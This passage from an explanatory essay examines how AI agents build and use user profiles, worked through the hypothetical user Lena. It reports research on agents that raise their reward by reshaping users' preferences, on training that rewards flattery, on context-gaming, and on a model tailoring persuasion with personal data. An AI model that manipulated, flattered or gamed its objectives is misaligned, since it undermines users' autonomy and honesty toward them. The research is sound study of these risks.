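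Keeping the history makes mistakes easier to repair. *MemMachine* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores every message with its time and speaker, alongside a profile that it keeps up to date. When it retrieves a message, it also fetches the one before and the two after, so it is more likely to recover context that explains a request, such as a dentist's appointment. The researchers argue that systems which repeatedly extract and rewrite facts accumulate errors. They work for the company that makes MemMachine, but their argument is plausible because nobody can check a rewritten profile without the original messages.

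Old entries also must not interfere with current ones. Stanford HAI recommends separate operations for updating an entry, retiring it and correcting it. The distinction matters when an agent reviews its past decisions. If Lena lowers her minimum charge to 50 per cent, the old figure was right until that day. But if the agent misheard her in the first place, it should correct the figure and review any decision based on it.

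### How agents handle changed preferences

Recalling an update is easier than acting on it. The company behind MemMachine reports that its best configuration correctly answered 93.0 per cent of questions on LongMemEval, which tests memory of long chat histories, including facts that change along the way.

*Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder test, in which agents serve 20 simulated users over 25 sessions each of everyday tasks. Users' preferences and circumstances change, and later requests leave out details that the agent should remember. For example, one user changes what she eats, and the agent later has to combine this with a routine it has learned for the messaging program Slack. Nobody corrects the agent's memory between sessions. The table shows how often agents fully completed tasks that involved using other software.

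| Memory | Whole task completed |
|---|---|
| Correct memories supplied | 83.9% |
| Hermes | 26.3% |
| Claude Code | 22.4% |
| Long history in the model's input | 21.5% |
| OpenClaw | 15.1% |
| Mem0 | 12.4% |

Agents with the correct memories usually succeeded, so most of the difficulty was in keeping and finding them. Partial success was common. Claude Code got 71.9 per cent of individual steps right, but one outdated preference can make a whole task fail. Qin and colleagues also trained a memory manager, which succeeded in 40.8 per cent of all sessions, compared with 20.6 per cent for Claude Code's built-in memory. The trained manager had an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of task, though with different users.

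As the histories grew, the share of failures involving links between memories, such as which personal fact affects which routine, rose from 59.8 per cent early on to 72.9 per cent by the late sessions. For example, an agent may correctly store that Lena has a new car and still follow a charging rule that made sense only for the old one.

Another approach is to store less. *Personalize-then-Store* (Kim et al., 2026) simulated 20 users over up to 32 months, with life events that changed what they used an agent for. In its test, a memory system should keep a lasting preference until the user changes it, and a decision about a project until the project ends. Systems with limited space kept more of what mattered when they skipped conversations with no lasting importance, but only if they were reliably told which conversations those were. Methods that had to identify these conversations themselves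 brought only small gains.

Lena can link her charging rule to the things it depends on: her current car, her current job and her sister's address. When one of them changes, the agent can find the rule and ask her about it, even if she never mentions charging.

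## What a profile leaves out

An agent that checks Lena's entries at the right moments can keep them accurate, but an accurate profile still leaves things out. If the profile lacks the size of her car's battery, the agent can fill that gap with one question. Several philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists argue that other gaps would remain however many questions it asked.

### One person in several roles

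Suppose Lena buys electricity for a chain of care homes. She pays a little extra for clean power at home, but at work she takes the cheapest contract that guarantees supply, because the residents' fees pay for it. Her values are the same in both places, but at work she acts on aims that come with the job. An agent that applied her home profile there would spend the residents' money on her own preference for clean power.

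*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that this problem affects most preference data. When people rate a chatbot's replies, they judge how good each one is for a particular purpose, such as following instructions. A model fitted to those ratings is unlikely to work in other contexts. Gârbacea similarly argues that the same user may want one kind of answer when casually exploring a topic and another when making a critical decision.

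Adding contexts to the profile would help, and several of the formats described earlier can hold them. A "work" mode with its own weights would handle the care homes. It would handle overlapping roles less well, as when her sister rings during a meeting with a supplier, because a list of modes doesn't settle which one takes priority. Tan and colleagues also warn that an agent scored differently in each context may have an incentive to change the context. If work mode counts only price, for example, the agent could more easily score well by treating a doubtful case as work.

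They accept that a single score is reasonable for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people usually know how they would trade off cost and quality. Charging a car is mostly this kind of task. The objection matters more for an agent that handles Lena's whole life.

### Preferences without reasons

Tan and colleagues call preference a "thin" concept because it leaves out why a person ranks one option above another. They contrast it with "thick" concepts such as honesty or beauty, which both describe and evaluate. They suggest modelling a decision in three stages. Lena, for example, would first judge a tariff separately on carbon, cost and how the supplier treats its staff, then weigh these judgements against each other as far as she can, and finally choose. If her profile stores only the resulting preference, an agent can't repeat the weighing when something new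 comes up, such as a supplier that wants to control her charger.

The usual mathematics of rewards loses more than the reasons. It adds up a separate reward for each moment:

U = sum of R(s_t, a_t)

where s_t is the situation at time t and a_t is the action. Suppose Lena promised on Sunday to keep the car free for her sister on Thursday. A long drive on Thursday breaks the promise, but a reward for Thursday can reflect this only if the description of Thursday includes what she said on Sunday. A utility function that scores whole histories avoids the problem, but it is so flexible that her choices barely constrain it. A function that gives 1 to exactly what she did and 0 to everything else fits her record perfectly and is useless for predicting her next choice.

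Preferences can also reflect what someone has had to put up with. A person who couldn't afford heating for years may say they like a cold house. An agent that accurately records this preference could keep the house cold long after the person can afford to heat it.

A profile that stores reasons, as values cards and Lena's note about reaching her family do, can avoid much of this criticism, but somebody still has to apply those reasons to new cases. To judge whether an action is helpful, for instance, an agent has to work out what the other person is trying to achieve. People may also make up their reasons after choosing. Tan and colleagues acknowledge psychological theories on which reasons don't cause actions, but reply that reasons can still justify actions. Lena's past choices may therefore predict her next choice better than her stated reasons do, though her reasons remain a better guide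 to what she would accept on reflection.

Tan and colleagues conclude that a general assistant should follow agreed standards for good assistance instead of treating the user's preferences as its final aim. It would still need to learn Lena's preferences, but the standards would determine when to follow, question or refuse them. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) objects that such standards can conflict too, and that developers will probably keep using preferences because data on people's choices is abundant.

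### Choices the person has not yet made

Suppose Lena gets a job offer in another city just as her sister's baby is due. She knows the salary, the work and how often she could visit. Neither moving nor staying seems better to her, but she isn't indifferent, because then another £500 a year would settle it. Such cases appeared in the section on formal languages as missing rankings. The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks a relation does hold between the options, which she calls parity. They are comparable, although neither is better and they aren't equal.

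Chang's *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and making one slightly more creative wouldn't change this. But Mozart is clearly more creative than a terrible sculptor, whom Chang calls Talentlessi. A series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, could run from Talentlessi up to Michelangelo. Chang argues that one small improvement can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too. Since "better", "worse" and "equal" don't fit, she proposes a fourth relation, parity.

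The premise about small improvements is open to doubt because many small steps can lead from a clear case to an unclear one, as when someone gradually goes bald. Some philosophers instead hold that "better" is vague in these cases, or that one option is better but we can't tell which. Wang calls this last view a minority position. Sartre's student, torn between fighting the Nazis and caring for his mother, would find the choice hard even if he could foresee every consequence.

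Lena's agent doesn't have to settle this debate, but it does have to recognise hard choices, and her behaviour won't reveal them. If she takes the job, she may have preferred it all along, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it by thinking it over. A model may give each option a 50 per cent chance only because it lacks information about her. The agent also can't find hard choices by listing every option that no other beats on all counts. If one job pays £20,000 more than another but adds a minute to the journey to work, both jobs would be on the list, but most people would find the choice easy.

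Wang suggests giving the agent several scoring models with slightly different weights and treating a choice as hard when the models disagree. This resembles the range of weights described earlier. Wang doesn't test the idea, and someone would still have to decide how much the weights may differ.

In Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in Oxford's student newspaper, Chang argues that forcing a ranking on options that are on a par distorts a person's values. She wants AI to recognise these choices and hand them back to people, who can then commit to an option, even though building such systems would be expensive. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* gives her example of choosing a partner. By committing to Harry, you make him the best person for you to spend your life with, whereas if you drift into a relationship with him, he remains on a par with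 Tom and Dick.

If Chang is right, no profile written before the commitment could contain the preference, because it didn't exist yet. Many people will doubt that commitment alone can make an option more valuable. But even if they're right, Lena will have new reasons to go once she has promised her new employer, and her old profile couldn't have included those either.

Agents can still help with important decisions. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang welcomes help from machines with choosing careers and even with deciding whether to marry. How an agent should help depends on the stakes and the time available. It can pick between two equally appealing holidays itself, and a self-driving car in traffic has to act without consulting its passengers. Lena's agent could ask the employer for another week to consider the job offer, find out what flights home would cost and set out the main trade-offs,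 leaving the decision to her. Until she decides, her profile should list her preference as "undecided", even if she seems to be leaning one way. Afterwards, it should date her preference from the decision, so that nobody assumes it guided her earlier choices.

### A self that is still forming

The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt makes a broader claim in *Privacy as Protection of the Incomputable Self* (2019). She accepts that software can predict a great deal about people, but argues that it can compute the same person in many ways, depending on the data and target its designers choose, and that no single result is the full truth about them. From Lena's charging log, an electricity supplier might classify her as a price-sensitive customer, a network operator as a flexible load, and an insurer as a careful driver. All three descriptions could be accurate for their purposes, but calling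 any of them "Lena's profile" hides the fact that someone chose what to compute.

A list of dated entries also leaves out how a person connects the events of their life. In *The Constitution of Selves* (1996), the philosopher Marya Schechtman argues that people form their identities by understanding their experiences as parts of a continuing life story. The story has to fit the facts, and the person must be able to explain how its parts connect. A profile might record that Lena left a job in 2019. In her story, leaving could be a failure or the start of the career she wanted, and something that happens next year could change it from one to the other.

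Galen Strawson replies in *Against Narrativity* (2004) that some people, including himself, live well without experiencing their lives as stories. For people who do experience their lives as stories, a profile could include the story. Park and colleagues' interviews covered people's life stories, but the way people told them did little to improve predictions of their survey answers. That is weak evidence against Schechtman, because she is concerned with what makes someone the person they are rather than how they would answer a survey.

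*Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) considers whether people discover their true selves or create them through their choices. Its example is an environmentalist who has to decide whether to fly home to see family far away. Lena would face the same question if she took the job. Her choice might reveal whether nature or family matters more to her, but it might also help determine which does. The paper proposes a middle position in which the self is fairly stable in the short to medium term but changes over longer periods through experience and choice.

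They see this as a reason to build better profiles. Introspection doesn't fully reveal people's values, and a close friend may notice patterns in their behaviour that they miss themselves. A language model adapted to Lena's writing, conversations and past decisions might do the same, and it could keep learning as she changed. Their system is hypothetical, and they call its feasibility uncertain. Like any profile built from past behaviour, it would be a poor guide if Lena wanted to change.

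### What a model puts in the gaps

A language model can fill a gap in a profile by guessing from a demographic label. *Large language models that replace human participants* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) tested such guesses in studies with 3,200 people, covering 16 American identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Participants wrote answers as members of a group or imitated a group they didn't belong to. Four language models answered the same questions 100 times for each identity.

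The researchers compared the texts on six measures of similarity. With four models, this gave 24 comparisons for each identity on the question of what it is like to have that identity in America, and 48 across two political questions. The table shows how often the models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to what members of the group wrote.

| Identity given to the model | Life in America | Political questions |
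|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 of 24 | 15 of 48 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |
| Non-binary person | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |

When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see images of crowds at the border. No such pattern appeared when the task was to judge whether a message was toxic or to rephrase one positively, perhaps because people's identities made little difference to their answers on those tasks.

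One proposed cause is the training text. Online text rarely states its author's identity, so when it names a group, an outsider may well have written it. In a further experiment that gives this some support, names common among Black Americans usually produced answers closer to those of Black participants than the label "Black person" did, although names helped less for White identities.

The models also made groups look too uniform. On nearly every measure, their 100 answers varied less than people's, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically used only three of five answer categories. The researchers attribute this to training that rewards the most likely text. Raising the models' temperature, a setting that makes output more random, didn't fix this, because GPT-4 began to produce nonsense before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's.

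These models date from 2023, so the counts don't describe current ones. Wang and colleagues expect both problems to last as long as developers train models mainly to predict online text. Fell's newer agents also gave overly uniform answers, but his study didn't compare them with outsiders' imitations. Ahn and colleagues' results for trained agents showed that more variety doesn't necessarily make agents more accurate.

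A profile should record what a person needs, as ISO/IEC 24751 does, instead of a group they belong to, partly because an entry such as "impaired vision" can lead an agent to guess that person's views on unrelated subjects.

### Searching among imperfect copies

Omissions and errors can do more damage when software uses profiles to choose among many people. Some dating platforms have AI clones of their users talk to one another to find good matches. *Artificial Intelligence Clones* (Liang, 2025) uses a mathematical model to compare such a search with meeting a few people in person.

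Each person in the model is a point in a space of k attributes, such as humour, punctuality and attitude to religion. Suppose Omar is looking for a partner. He is at the centre, and everyone else is equally likely to be anywhere in a ball of radius 1 around him. He wants the person closest to him. If he meets people himself, he learns their true distance. The platform only has their clones:

clone = true position + noise

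The noise is a separate, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ on each attribute of every clone, including Omar's. The platform picks the person whose clone is closest to Omar's, but his satisfaction depends on the true distance between him and that person.

If Omar meets people in person, the chance that one of them is within distance r is r^k, the share of the ball's volume that lies that close to him. The chance that all of m people are further away is (1 − r^k)^m. Integrating this from 0 to 1 gives the expected distance of the closest:

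one person: k / (k + 1)

better of two: k / (k + 1) − k / ((k + 1)(2k + 1))

With many attributes, a second meeting therefore brings Omar closer by about 1/(2k).

For the platform, Liang first proves that people whose clones are closer tend to be closer themselves. The platform's best possible result is therefore a clone in exactly the same position as Omar's. Two clones can coincide only if the noise exactly cancels the true distance between the people, so that distance follows the distribution of the noise, cut off at 1. Its average is

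∫ r^k e^(−r²/4σ²) dr / ∫ r^(k−1) e^(−r²/4σ²) dr

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. This average stays above zero however many people join the platform, whereas the in-person distance falls towards zero as Omar meets more people. Some finite number of meetings therefore always beats the platform. With one attribute and σ = 0.05, that number is 17.

With more attributes, the number eventually drops to two. When k is large, r^k is tiny unless r is close to 1, so nearly everyone is near the edge of the ball. The exponential term hardly varies there, so it almost cancels out of the two integrals, leaving k / (k + 1), the average distance of a random person. The platform's advantage over a random choice shrinks faster than the benefit of a second meeting, which shrinks in proportion to 1/k.

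Liang simulated a platform with 10,000 candidates. The table shows Omar's average distance from his match.

| Attributes | One random person | Better of two in person | Platform's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5000 | 0.3346 | 0.0551 |
| 5 | 0.8333 | 0.7554 | 0.1743 |
| 50 | 0.9804 | 0.9709 | 0.9126 |
| 150 | 0.9934 | 0.9902 | 0.9903 |
| 300 | 0.9967 | 0.9951 | 0.9959 |

Two meetings do as well as the platform at about 150 attributes, but by then neither method does much better than picking someone at random. The crossover also depends on pool size, and for an unlimited pool Liang's formula puts it at about 600 attributes with σ = 0.05. The paper gives the simulation's noise as a variance of 0.05, but the results fit a standard deviation of 0.05. With one attribute, a variance of 0.05 would put the platform's choice about 0.25 away, not 0.055.

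The result relies on several assumptions:

- All the attributes matter equally and can't be predicted from one another. If five attributes determine whether two people get on, the platform wins easily. Liang cites studies of romantic compatibility which suggest that it can't be reduced to a few attributes.
- Omar judges people perfectly when he meets them. Real first meetings can be misleading, which would reduce the advantage of meeting in person.
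- The noise on each attribute stays the same as k grows, although everyone stays within the same ball. People then differ less on each attribute, so the noise gradually drowns out the differences.

Changing the last assumption can reverse the result for an unlimited pool. Suppose the variance of the noise in each comparison were always half that of the real differences. The platform could then find someone about 0.71 away regardless of the number of attributes, and would do better than any fixed number of meetings once k was large enough. But no real pool is big enough for this. With 150 attributes and perfect clones of 10,000 people, Omar's match would still be about 0.94 away on average.

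Liang also shows that making clones more accurate keeps improving the match, while adding candidates eventually stops helping. This gives an advantage to people whose clones are more accurate. Suppose the platform has two equally large groups that differ only in the quality of their data, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 in one and 0.10 in the other. If Omar belongs to the better-recorded group and the pool is unlimited, Liang's formula implies that about half of his matches would come from his own group when there are ten attributes, and about 93 per cent when there are 100.

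### What more data could repair

More data can fill a gap in Lena's profile only if the missing fact already exists. No fixed description, however detailed, can include facts about her that don't exist yet.

| Missing from the profile | Could more data supply it today? |
|---|---|
| Lena's aims at work | Yes, if the agent asks |
| Her reason for the 60 per cent rule | Yes, in her own words |
| Her views, where the model guesses from a group | Yes, her own answers can replace the guess |
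| How her reasons apply to an unforeseen case | Partly, since past decisions are a guide but someone still has to judge |
| Which job she will commit to | No, she hasn't decided |
| What leaving her job in 2019 will come to mean to her | No, it depends on later events |

Frequent updates help with the last two, because the agent can add Lena's decision as soon as she makes it. They don't help while she is still deciding, which is when she might ask the agent for advice. A longer profile could even make matters worse then, if it let a model argue more convincingly for an option she hadn't chosen.

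### Friends, doctors and forms

People also rely on partial descriptions of one another. Lena's friends have never seen her at work, her doctor knows little about her family, and a hospital form may contain only a page of ticked boxes about her. All of them can still help her. Similarly, Wang points out in the paper on hard choices that people have trusted older software with decisions for decades without expecting it to recognise a hard choice. It would be a double standard to object to AI agents merely because they can't either.

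This is a good answer to the objection that an incomplete profile is useless, but it is less reassuring about an agent with broad powers. Wang notes that AI systems often have more general tasks and less direct supervision than older programs. A friend who suggests that Lena should take the job can see her hesitate and ask why, and Lena can say that the friend has misunderstood her. Her doctor sees only part of her life but normally needs her consent before treating her. The hospital can leave her reasons and ambitions off its form because the staff use it only for her care. An agent that uses one profile for her car, her post and her job applications has no such limit unless Lena or its developer sets one.

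## Effects of a profile on the person it describes

A profile that guides many of Lena's decisions can also change her. Her agent may filter what she sees, so she forms her preferences from fewer options. She may read the description, accept it and start to behave as it says. Companies that obtain the profile may use it to persuade her. Filtering and acceptance can both make a false entry true, and then comparing the entry with Lena's behaviour will no longer reveal the mistake.

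### How an agent can make its own record true

Suppose Lena's agent has wrongly concluded that she "cares more about price than about carbon". Each month it can show her either every tariff on the market or only the cheapest. At first, Lena rates the full list 6 out of 10 and the short list 4, because she misses the greener tariffs. After a month of seeing only cheap tariffs, she starts to judge them by price alone. She rates the short list 9 and would rate the full list 5, because the full list seems cluttered.

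| What the agent shows | Month 1 | Month 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full list in both months | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Cheapest tariffs in both months | 4 | 9 | 13 |

An agent that maximises Lena's total satisfaction over two months will show her only the cheapest tariffs, because switching lists halfway gives a lower total. By the second month, its entry about her has become correct. If she tested the agent again, it would match her decisions better than before, although nobody had corrected the profile. An agent that filtered tariffs by the entry, without maximising anything, would have the same effect.

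Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse such cases mathematically. Standard methods give a person one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues let it depend on θ, the person's state of mind, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions and which the AI system's actions can change. In simplified notation, the person's total satisfaction, as they judge it at each moment, is

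real-time total = sum of R(s_t, a_t; θ_t)

where s_t and a_t are again the situation and the action at time t. In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates this at −100 to begin with, but at +100 once he believes them. The first two rounds cancel out, so a system that plans for three or more rounds gets a higher total by converting him.

The system's choice therefore depends on how far ahead it plans. An agent that planned one month ahead would show Lena the full list, which scores 6 to the short list's 4. An agent that planned a year ahead would show her the short list, which scores 103 to the full list's 72. Carroll and colleagues study cases with two possible reward functions and no way back to the first. They prove that a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change if the average reward afterwards is higher than any it could achieve without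 the change. Planning less far ahead doesn't reliably prevent influence, because some influence raises reward immediately. Clickbait, for example, gets clicks today but erodes trust later, which is one reason YouTube explored longer planning.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible aims for a system. Four of them would have these results for Lena:

| Whose judgement counts | What the agent shows | Main weakness |
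|---|---|---|
| Lena's at each moment | Cheapest tariffs | Can reward the agent for changing her |
| Lena's at the end | Cheapest tariffs | Ignores what she thought beforehand |
| Lena's at the start | Full list | Can hold her to views she has good reason to drop |
| Every version of Lena that could arise | Full list | Often allows the agent to do nothing useful |

"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight definitions of alignment for people whose preferences can change, and finds that each either risks unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious. It also argues that the usual way of training chatbots resembles judging a system by the views a person holds after the interaction, since people rate a reply after reading it. This can reward a model for flattering them.

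These small invented cases show what a perfect maximiser would do, which may differ from what current products do. The same numbers could also result from either manipulation or teaching. Ratings of 4 and then 9 could describe an agent that made Lena practise Spanish, which was dull in the first month and enjoyable in the second. Carroll and colleagues similarly point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence on Bob seem desirable. To judge Lena's case, we also need to know whether she agreed to the change and could still see the alternatives.

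### When people accept the description

A description can change people even if nobody filters what they see. In *Kinds of People*, the philosopher Ian Hacking (2006) calls people "moving targets" because studying and classifying them changes them, so they are no longer quite the same kind of people. He calls this the looping effect.

In *Making Up People* (London Review of Books), Hacking gives the example of multiple personality, which a few psychiatrists began to diagnose around 1970. Patients at first had two or three personalities, but within a decade the average was 17. This influenced the diagnosis, and therapists began trying to draw out more personalities. Clinics, training weekends and television talk shows spread the idea. Hacking's argument doesn't depend on whether the diagnosis was sound. He claims that by 1985 people could understand themselves and live among others as "multiples",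 which nobody did in 1955.

Hacking writes about categories that experts apply to many people, so Lena's private profile is only a partial parallel. A closer parallel would be a label such as "price-sensitive customer" that an energy supplier applied to thousands of households and used in designing its offers.

People may also resist a label. Hacking's best-known example is homosexuality, which doctors treated as a medical condition until gay people took back control of how others classified them. Lena might read in her profile that she cares more about price than carbon, and choose the greenest tariff to prove the agent wrong. Whether she accepts the entry or rebels against it, her later choices are no longer independent evidence of whether it is accurate.

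Tsou (2025), in *Hacking on Looping Effects and Kinds of People*, accepts that labels affect people but argues that some labels stay accurate anyway, and that looping effects are less common than Hacking suggests. In his view, a label needs revising only if it changes a significant number of people in the same way. He thinks introversion remains a useful category because it has a stable biological basis. If he is right, a trait score may be more likely to stay accurate after Lena sees it than a guess about her views on tariffs. But behaviour can change even when a trait is stable. An introvert who reads that she "avoids parties" might turn down an invitation she would otherwise have accepted.

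There is little evidence on how often this happens with personal profiles. One man in the study by Yun and colleagues began to doubt his own concern for national security after reading the model's explanation, and some of Fell's participants adopted their agent's view. Neither study measured whether people then behaved differently. Until there is better evidence, cautious wording seems sensible. A profile could state what Lena did ("chose the cheapest tariff three times") rather than what kind of person she is ("is price-conscious").

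### Persuasion with personal data

A seller's agent could use Lena's profile to influence what she buys. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) tested how much such information helps. In the study, 240 American adults with stock-market experience ranked three unnamed drug companies as long-term investments, discussed them with GPT-5.4, and then ranked them again. The model argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned in advance, whether or not it suited the person.

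For half of the participants, the model matched its style to their Big Five scores by adjusting features such as punctuation, hedging and reply length. For a separately chosen half, it tied its arguments to their circumstances and values, including their job, income, household and scores on Schwartz's four broad groups of values. The evidence about the companies and the order of the arguments stayed the same.

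| | Changed their ranking | Average movement towards the AI's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Circumstances and values used | 59.2% | 1.48 |
| Circumstances and values not used | 35.0% | 0.98 |
| Style matched | 53.3% | 1.22 |
| Style not matched | 40.8% | 1.25 |

The last column is the reduction in the total number of places by which a person's ranking differed from the AI's. Participants started 2.65 places away on average, and the maximum was 4. After the researchers corrected for the number of tests, only the effects of using circumstances and values were statistically significant.

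Those effects did not appear on every measure. Participants also rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to invest in each company. The gap between their ratings of the AI's first and last choices shifted toward the AI's ranking by about 27 points, whether or not the AI used their circumstances and values. Much of the influence therefore came from the conversation itself, and the personal details mainly affected how people ordered three close options.

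A person's circumstances can justify changing a ranking. Someone near retirement, for example, may want less risk. But the model made personalized arguments for all six possible rankings, so it was tailoring its arguments to the person rather than its advice.

Participants noticed the tailoring and reported feeling more influenced (5.20 out of 7, compared with 4.46). Their ratings of the AI's trustworthiness, likeability and correctness were not detectably higher, so a company that monitored only those ratings would miss the effect. Noticing the tailoring didn't protect people from it. Rahman and colleagues cite other experiments in which labelling a message as AI-written or personalised did not remove its influence.

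Earlier studies reached different conclusions about how much personal data adds to persuasion. In the research that Rahman and colleagues review, advertisements matched to people's inferred personality got more clicks and purchases, and printed health advice worked better when it was tailored, across 57 studies. But political messages that AI tailored to people's demographic and political profiles were no more persuasive than untargeted ones. In short online debates, AI with access to participants' personal details changed their views more often than human opponents did, though this comparison also reflects other differences between AI and people. Larger studies of conversations found that a model's training and instructions affected persuasion more than personalisation did, and that relevant facts and evidence were central to persuasion.

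The stock experiment found no clear effect from matching style, which agrees with an earlier study in which matching a system's style to users' personalities improved their opinion of it but didn't make it more persuasive. However, participants in the stock experiment noticed the style matching much less than the personal arguments, so a stronger version might have worked. The experiment also involved no real money and only one short conversation. The model used values together with income, age and other facts, so the result doesn't show how much a seller would gain from Lena's values scores alone.

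### What people accept and want to control

People's reactions to a profile depend partly on who will use it. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) drew inferences from the ChatGPT histories of 18 regular users, who rated 215 of those inferences.

| Use of the inference | Average comfort, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| The AI platform improves future conversations | 3.75 |
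| Advertisers choose relevant advertisements | 2.58 |
| Other companies' tools personalise actions for the user | 2.34 |

Participants were more curious than distressed, although 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Inferences that were both intrusive and surprising had an average comfort rating of 1.74, compared with 4.82 for those that were neither.

Accuracy alone didn't make an inference acceptable. Participants thought 23 of the 166 inferences they considered accurate weren't useful for the system to know. One person, who used ChatGPT mainly for work, saw no need for it to remember family matters. Wrong inferences also caused discomfort, as when someone pasted in a job advertisement and the software treated a detail in it as a fact about them. Participants were generally more willing to share inferences about their interests than about their relationships, so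 Lena might share that she likes electric cars but not a note about her sister.

The sample was small and very familiar with AI. Each recipient was paired with a different use, so the ratings don't show whether people objected to the recipient or the use. About half of the participants found it hard to imagine tools that act for them. Still, the low score for these tools suggests that people who accept personalised chat may not accept personalised action.

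Participants wanted to correct mistakes, stop some accurate inferences from leaving the platform, and have others expire when the task that produced them ended. Some wanted to approve each action an outside tool took. Monteiro and colleagues also recommend showing users each new inference with the messages it was based on, so that users can accept or reject it before the system uses it. The researchers acknowledge that constant approval requests could become a burden.

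Sharing less detail could make some of these requests unnecessary. *Puda* (Maeda, Asai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets people share their browsing history, keywords from it, or only broad categories from a fixed list. In a travel-planning test, the categories achieved 97.2 per cent of the detailed history's personalisation score. A language model did the scoring, so travellers might have noticed a larger difference.

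### What the law requires

The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their preferences, interests, reliability or behaviour. This covers the inferred entries in Lena's profile. A company may profile her if it has a legal basis, such as her consent, but she has the right to see her data and have mistakes corrected. The company has to stop profiling her for direct marketing if she objects.

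Stricter rules apply to data that reveals someone's health, sexual orientation, political opinions, or religious or philosophical beliefs. A company needs explicit consent or another specific ground to process it. A written values profile can easily contain such data, for example if Lena explains that she gives to charity because of her faith.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that software makes alone, including through profiling. One of the GDPR's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it. A company that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human review, give their view and contest the decision.

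In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision restricted by the GDPR if a lender relies heavily on the score. A company that supplies scores about people therefore can't always leave responsibility to the company that uses them. In 2025, the United Kingdom loosened its version of the rule to allow more automated decisions, provided that companies offer safeguards such as human review, but it kept tighter limits for sensitive data.

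If a supplier's software refused Lena a contract because of her profile, Article 22 might well apply. It probably wouldn't apply to the order in which an agent lists tariffs, because one list has too small an effect. Yet in the two-month example, a series of such lists changed her preferences.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned the use of AI to predict whether someone will commit a crime if the prediction is based solely on profiling or personality traits. Police could not use AI to label someone a likely thief because of a low conscientiousness score alone. They could still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. The ban covers only crime prediction, so an employer's use of the same score falls under other rules.

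The Act also bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban might not cover a seller's agent that used accurate facts in an argument tailored to Lena, even if the argument changed her mind.

### Personalisation within bounds

Even without the profile, an agent could narrow Lena's choice of tariffs. Gebreegziabher and colleagues tested web-browsing agents without any user information and found that they leaned towards cheap or popular options.

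A common default also serves some people much worse than others. In Gârbacea's example, 60 per cent of a model's raters prefer direct answers and 40 per cent prefer cautious ones. Training on the average makes the model direct, which suits the minority badly. The problem grows when people differ in several ways. If preferences about formality, detail and tone each split 60 to 40 independently, only about 22 per cent of people are in the majority on all three, and about 6 per cent are in the minority on all three. Gârbacea argues that personalisation can help these people without making the model worse for anyone else. Her argument is convincing for the style of an answer but less so for its content, where she accepts that personalisation can create filter bubbles and lock in people's existing values.

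A profile may also help people understand themselves. Giubilini and colleagues argue that someone who doesn't know which of their conflicting desires they identify with will find it hard to live authentically. Their proposed adviser would learn from texts the person chose and could run on the person's own device. Some of Monteiro's participants reported learning about themselves. One compared the inferences to a journal and said they revealed patterns the chat logs alone hadn't.

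People can also believe they have learned something about themselves when a description is merely plausible. Lena could guard against this by writing her own account of how she chooses tariffs before she reads her agent's. If the two differ, she can check both against her next few choices, as long as the agent shows her the full list of tariffs.

*Personalisation within Bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) proposes three layers of rules. Governments set limits that nobody can switch off, companies add their own restrictions and requirements, and users adapt the model within those limits. Lena could ask her agent to be blunt and to favour cheap tariffs, but not to help her defraud her supplier.

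Such limits work better for single requests than against gradual influence, because each short list of tariffs would be acceptable by itself. Companies could use their layer to add rules that apply over time. For example, they could require the agent to show Lena the whole market twice a year, and forbid it to count her choices from a filtered list as evidence for the profile entry used to filter that list.
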